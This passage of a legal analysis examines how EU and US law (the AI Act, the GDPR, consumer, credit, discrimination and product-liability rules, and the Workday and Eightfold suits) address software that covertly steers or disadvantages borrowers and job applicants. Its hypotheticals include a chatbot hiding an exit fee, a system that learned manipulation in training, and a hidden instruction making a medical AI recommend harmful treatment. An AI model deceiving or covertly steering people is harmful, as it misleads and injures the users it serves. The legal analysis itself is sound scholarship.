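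- This causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a case fails if any element of the ban is missing. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but regulators will probably follow them. Under them, a system can be purposefully manipulative because it learned a manipulative technique in training, even if no person intended it to. Financial harm can also count, under Recital 29 of the Act, if it is serious enough.

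The bank chatbot that recommended a bond fund without mentioning the exit fee meets most of these conditions. By omitting the fee, it deceived the man with £8,000, and he chose a product he would otherwise have avoided. Significant harm is the doubtful condition, since the fee might cost him only a couple of hundred pounds. A regulator would have a stronger case if it could show that thousands of customers suffered the same loss.

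Ranking software that quietly marks down a job applicant seems to fall outside the ban, because it affects what happens after she applies and doesn't distort any decision she makes. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) also treats a decision the person would not otherwise have made as a separate element of the ban.

But the ban may still apply, because its wording doesn't require the person whose behaviour the system distorts to be the person it harms. If a developer hides a penalty in the software that lowers an applicant's ranking, and a recruiter rejects her because he trusts that ranking, the software has arguably deceived the recruiter and harmed the applicant. This argument would fail if the employer had ordered the penalty, because the employer would have known about it, or if the software rejected her without any human decision.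 The ban is therefore weakest where the deployer has the most control. No court has yet ruled on the argument.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies even without deception, but only if the system distorts the person's behaviour, so it has the same gap.

The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) may fill part of the gap, because it can apply even when nobody's decision has been distorted. It covers systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. One of the Commission's examples is an insurer that sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank. An employer that scored applicants on their private social-media posts might also break this rule, but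 a lender that scored borrowers on their repayment history would not.

### Unfair practices and discrimination

EU consumer law also focuses on decisions. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company may not mislead customers, even by omission, if this is likely to make an average consumer make a purchasing decision she would not otherwise make. The directive covers the bank's chatbot more easily than Article 5 does, because it doesn't require significant harm. It doesn't protect the job applicant, who isn't buying anything.

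American law is broader here. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The practice does not have to distort anyone's decision, and the commission has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Secretly lowering a customer's credit limit could qualify. But only the government can sue under this Act, and banks answer to other agencies that apply a similar test. A customer can complain and hope that an agency acts, or try her state's consumer law.

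Discrimination law covers many silent changes of circumstances because it concerns how a company treats people rather than what they choose. In both Europe and the United States, it also covers some unintended effects, where a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. Europeans call this indirect discrimination and Americans call it disparate impact.

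Under EU law, an employer's secrecy can count against it in a discrimination case. In Danfoss (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In Meister (2012), a rejected applicant asked whether the company had hired someone else and why. The court held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as evidence of discrimination.

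In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling U.S. federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact cases. The order did not change the statutes, and private plaintiffs still bring such cases, as a lawyer notes in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

Discrimination laws protect only listed traits and activities. An employer in the United States may not reject someone for belonging to a union, for example. But if a lender's software gives a customer worse terms because she once wrote a rude review of its app, the lender has probably not broken any of these laws.

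### Whether anyone must tell her

EU law includes several duties to notify people, most of which apply only to particular kinds of decision. Online shops must tell customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Since 20 November 2026, the new Consumer Credit Directive has required lenders to do the same when they use automated processing to personalise an offer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to tell people about solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

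The AI Act adds a duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. The duty was to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027.

None of these notices has to reveal which way a system steers people. A lender can comply by telling a borrower that software personalised her offer, without telling her that it raised her rate, so the steering would still be covert.

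American notices are older and more specific. If a lender uses a credit report to give someone materially worse terms than a large share of its customers get, it must send her a risk-based pricing notice. One permitted alternative to comparing customers directly is to find the credit score that about 40% of the lender's borrowers exceed and send the notice to everyone below it. A lender can instead send all applicants their credit scores. Either way, the borrower learns about her credit report but not about other data that may have affected her rate.

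Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone much further by requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it in April 2026, the federal Department of Justice joined on xAI's side, and the court suspended enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). On 14 May, the governor signed a narrower law that removed the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports.

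Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the law's focus as notice, record-keeping and human review. The state's attorney general still has to settle the details of disclosure.

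The "materially influence" test can apply to small interventions because it concerns how much the tool affects the decision, not the size of a hidden adjustment inside it. If the tool largely determines who makes a shortlist, the law should cover it even when the steering is only a two-point deduction.

California's legislature has concentrated on dismissals, passing SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, at the end of its 2026 session. The bill would bar employers from firing or disciplining a worker solely because of an AI system's output, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to review the decision, and the worker could ask for the data behind it. The bill would take effect on 1 July 2027 if Governor Newsom signs it, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend,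 But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). He vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

Even if SB 947 takes effect, it would not help someone the software kept from being hired. California's privacy regulations are more relevant. From January 2027, businesses must give notice before letting software replace human judgement in decisions such as hiring, and must answer requests for information about how the software works.

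### Getting the reasons

The strongest right to be given reasons for a decision is in the GDPR. Article 22 restricts significant decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, and Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies used to be able to deflect requests for this information easily by replying that a person had made the final decision or that the logic was a trade secret.

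In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score as a decision of its own, and the bank didn't know how it was calculated.

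This reasoning could also apply to hiring software. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, reviewers mostly chose the candidates that a severely biased AI recommended. An applicant could cite this result to argue that her employer draws strongly on the software's ranking, even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision. But she would need evidence about her own employer, and courts would have to decide how much influence is enough.

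In February 2025, the court made it harder for companies to withhold explanations by claiming trade secrecy. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said a complex formula would not be enough, and suggested that a company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims some of the information is secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the secrecy against the customer's right to know.

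An explanation of this kind could expose covert steering, for example by showing that an applicant would have scored higher under another name. But a dishonest company could leave that out, and the applicant would then need a regulator or court to examine the logs.

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that a deployer makes using the output of a high-risk system, so it still applies when a human is involved in the decision. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Legislators did not postpone Article 86, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so the right is hard to rely on before then.

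Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. If a lender offers worse terms and the borrower accepts them, the law treats the offer as a counteroffer, not a refusal, and the duty mostly disappears. A company that wants to steer borrowers without explaining itself is therefore better off charging them more than turning them down.

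### Proving that the software caused the loss

A person who learns that software marked her down still has to show that this caused her a loss. Civil courts commonly require her to prove that the loss would probably not have happened otherwise, and claims over small interventions often fail that test.

Take the job seeker who sent 50 applications. Without interference, she had a 36.4% chance of getting no offer in a year. With the software against her, the chance was 44.6%. If she got no offer, the probability that the software was the reason is

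(q₁ − q₀) / q₁ = (0.446 − 0.364) / 0.446 ≈ 18%

Here q₀ is her chance of getting no offer without the interference and q₁ is her chance with it, assuming the interference never helps her. To push the result above 50%, the software would have to more than double her chance of getting no offer, which means cutting her chance at each employer from 2% to about 0.6%, instead of to 1.6%. She could therefore lose even if she proved beyond doubt that all 50 employers had steered her.

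Some courts avoid this all-or-nothing result by compensating people for the chance they lost. In the English case of Chaplin v Hicks (1911), a theatre manager ran a beauty contest with 50 finalists and 12 prizes, and failed to give one finalist a fair opportunity to attend the judging. She won £100 in damages, though nobody could know whether she would have won a prize. French courts also compensate lost chances. Under this approach, the job seeker might recover 18% of what a job would have been worth to her.

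EU discrimination law goes further for job applicants. In Draehmpaehl (1997), the Court of Justice held that a victim of sex discrimination in hiring must get compensation even if she would not have got the job without the discrimination. A country may cap the award at three months' salary in that case, but the employer has to prove that the case applies. This would be the hardest point for her to prove herself, because the employer holds all the applications. She still has to produce facts that suggest discrimination, and she has none if an AI system steered her for a reason the law doesn't list.

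### Product liability in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also makes it easier for people injured by defective products to prove causation. It covers software, including AI systems that customers use online, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. EU countries had until that date to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older software stays under a 1985 directive, but a substantial update can bring it under the new one.

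The claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, and the directive has several presumptions to help her:

- If she makes a plausible case and the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctions.
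- If she has shown a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that the defect or the link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The last one seems designed with AI in mind, and the directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. A claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works to show that doing so is too hard.

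But the directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Recital 24 expressly excludes discrimination, privacy breaches and "pure economic loss", which is money lost without any of the damage listed above. The directive therefore doesn't compensate people for a worse job, a lower credit limit or a higher interest rate, even when the software clearly caused it.

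The directive could apply to steering that injures people. If a hidden instruction led a medical AI to recommend a harmful treatment, a patient could claim for her injuries and the income she lost because of them. The company might reply that the directive doesn't cover mere information, and courts will have to decide whether an AI system's advice is information or part of how a product works. A job applicant who became clinically depressed after a year of unfair rejections would have a much weaker claim. She would have to show that the software lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect, and software that ranks CVs badly is not obviously unsafe.

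In 2022, the European Commission separately proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more of these losses. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and its AI system's output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Those rules could have helped people recover purely financial losses where national law compensates them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

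The GDPR fills part of the gap. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of the regulation, however minor the harm. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that they must prove actual harm and that the breach caused it. To avoid liability, the company then has to show that it was not responsible in any way.

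### Two American lawsuits

Plaintiffs in two American lawsuits against suppliers of hiring software try different ways around the problem of proof. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its software rejected him. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) points out that he does not claim Workday was his employer. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed part of their screening to it. The ruling matters for any case in which one supplier serves many employers.

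Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. The plaintiffs can therefore rely on statistics about how the software treats different groups, without proving that anyone at Workday intended to discriminate. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* lists the remaining federal claims, which concern race, sex, disability and age, and further claims under California law.

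In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed provisionally as a nationwide group action. Workday argues that federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts agree, HR Dive reports. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June, she had largely rejected Workday's challenge to the California claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she found a sufficient connection to the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there.

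The main dispute now is whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone the software affected. They asked to do so in September 2026, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too costly and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the provisional group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The company argues that the plaintiffs have not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers, and that most customers never used one of the three features at issue (Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*). The hearing is due in March 2027.

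Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has found that they do. Its argument about different customers and features is serious, because a statistical gap across all employers might come from only some of them. But if each applicant has to sue alone, few will have enough data to show a gap. The case also offers little to someone the software singled out for a personal reason, since she has no protected group's results to compare with others'.

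Two rejected applicants sued Eightfold, another supplier of hiring software, in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act rather than discrimination law. They allege that the company built profiles of applicants from sources such as social media, location data and web tracking, then rated their "likelihood of success" without their knowledge, according to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*. The plaintiffs argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like the firms that sell background checks. If so, Eightfold would have to give applicants access to their data and a way to correct mistakes, and employers would have to show an applicant the report before rejecting her because of it.

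Eightfold replies that it only sells software that employers use on information applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Its motion to dismiss, before the judge since July, was still undecided in autumn 2026, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance that favoured applying the Act to such data, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, FindLaw reports.

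If the Eightfold plaintiffs win, applicants would not have to prove that a score kept them from getting a job. For wilful violations, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss. But in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that people need some concrete harm to sue in federal court, and that a misleading credit file was not enough if nobody had sent it to a third party. Applicants whose scores reached employers are in a better position to sue.

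Many cases will end before a court tests any of this. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions that show an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

### One loan under both systems

Suppose a woman borrows 10,000 euros or dollars from her bank over five years. Customers with her record normally pay 7%. The bank's software has learned that people who use its app the way she does rarely compare offers, so it offers her 9%. The screen shows "your personal rate: 9%", and she accepts. No employee looks at the offer. She will pay about 570 more over the five years than she would have at 7%.

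| Claim | Result | Where it succeeds or fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU: banned manipulation | Probably fails | The bank showed her the true rate, and 570 may not be significant harm |
| EU: notice of a personalised offer | Succeeds | The software personalised the rate, though the bank need not tell her that it went up |
| EU: explanation under the GDPR | Probably succeeds | A court would have to accept that the higher rate affects her significantly |
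| EU: product liability | Fails | Her loss is purely financial |
| EU: damages under the GDPR | Possible | She must show that a breach caused the higher rate |
| US: reasons for adverse action | Fails | She accepted the bank's offer |
| US: risk-based pricing notice | Fails | The higher rate came from the bank's app data, not from a credit report |
| US: unfair practice | Doubtful | She could have compared offers, and only a government agency can bring the federal claim |
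| Both: discrimination | Fails | Failing to compare offers is not a protected trait |

Her most valuable right in the EU is the right to an explanation. The phone contract in the Austrian case was worth only €10 a month, which suggests that a decision can be significant without involving much money. That company, however, had refused the customer outright. If the bank answers honestly, it will have to tell her that she would have got a lower rate if she had behaved differently in the app.

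She could then claim damages if the bank had no right to use her app data this way or had never told her it was doing so. Causation is much easier to prove than for the job seeker, because someone can rerun the software without the app data and see whether the rate drops to 7%. If the breach was only a failure to tell her, the bank could reply that she would have accepted the loan anyway. Few people would go to court over €570, so she would probably need a consumer organisation to sue for many borrowers at once.

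In the United States, the borrower may never find out why she paid 9% interest. A court can order a bank to hand over its records, but normally only after she has stated a claim that survives a motion to dismiss. Without the records, she doesn't know what to claim. Colorado's new law might help her with a loan made in 2027, if the state's rules cover decisions about price.

Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the software had charged her more because of her ethnicity, she would have a discrimination claim in both places, though she would still have to find out the reason. If the screen had described 9% as "the best rate we can offer you", the bank would have misled her about the price. She could then use consumer law in the EU and in many American states, although her loss would still be 570.
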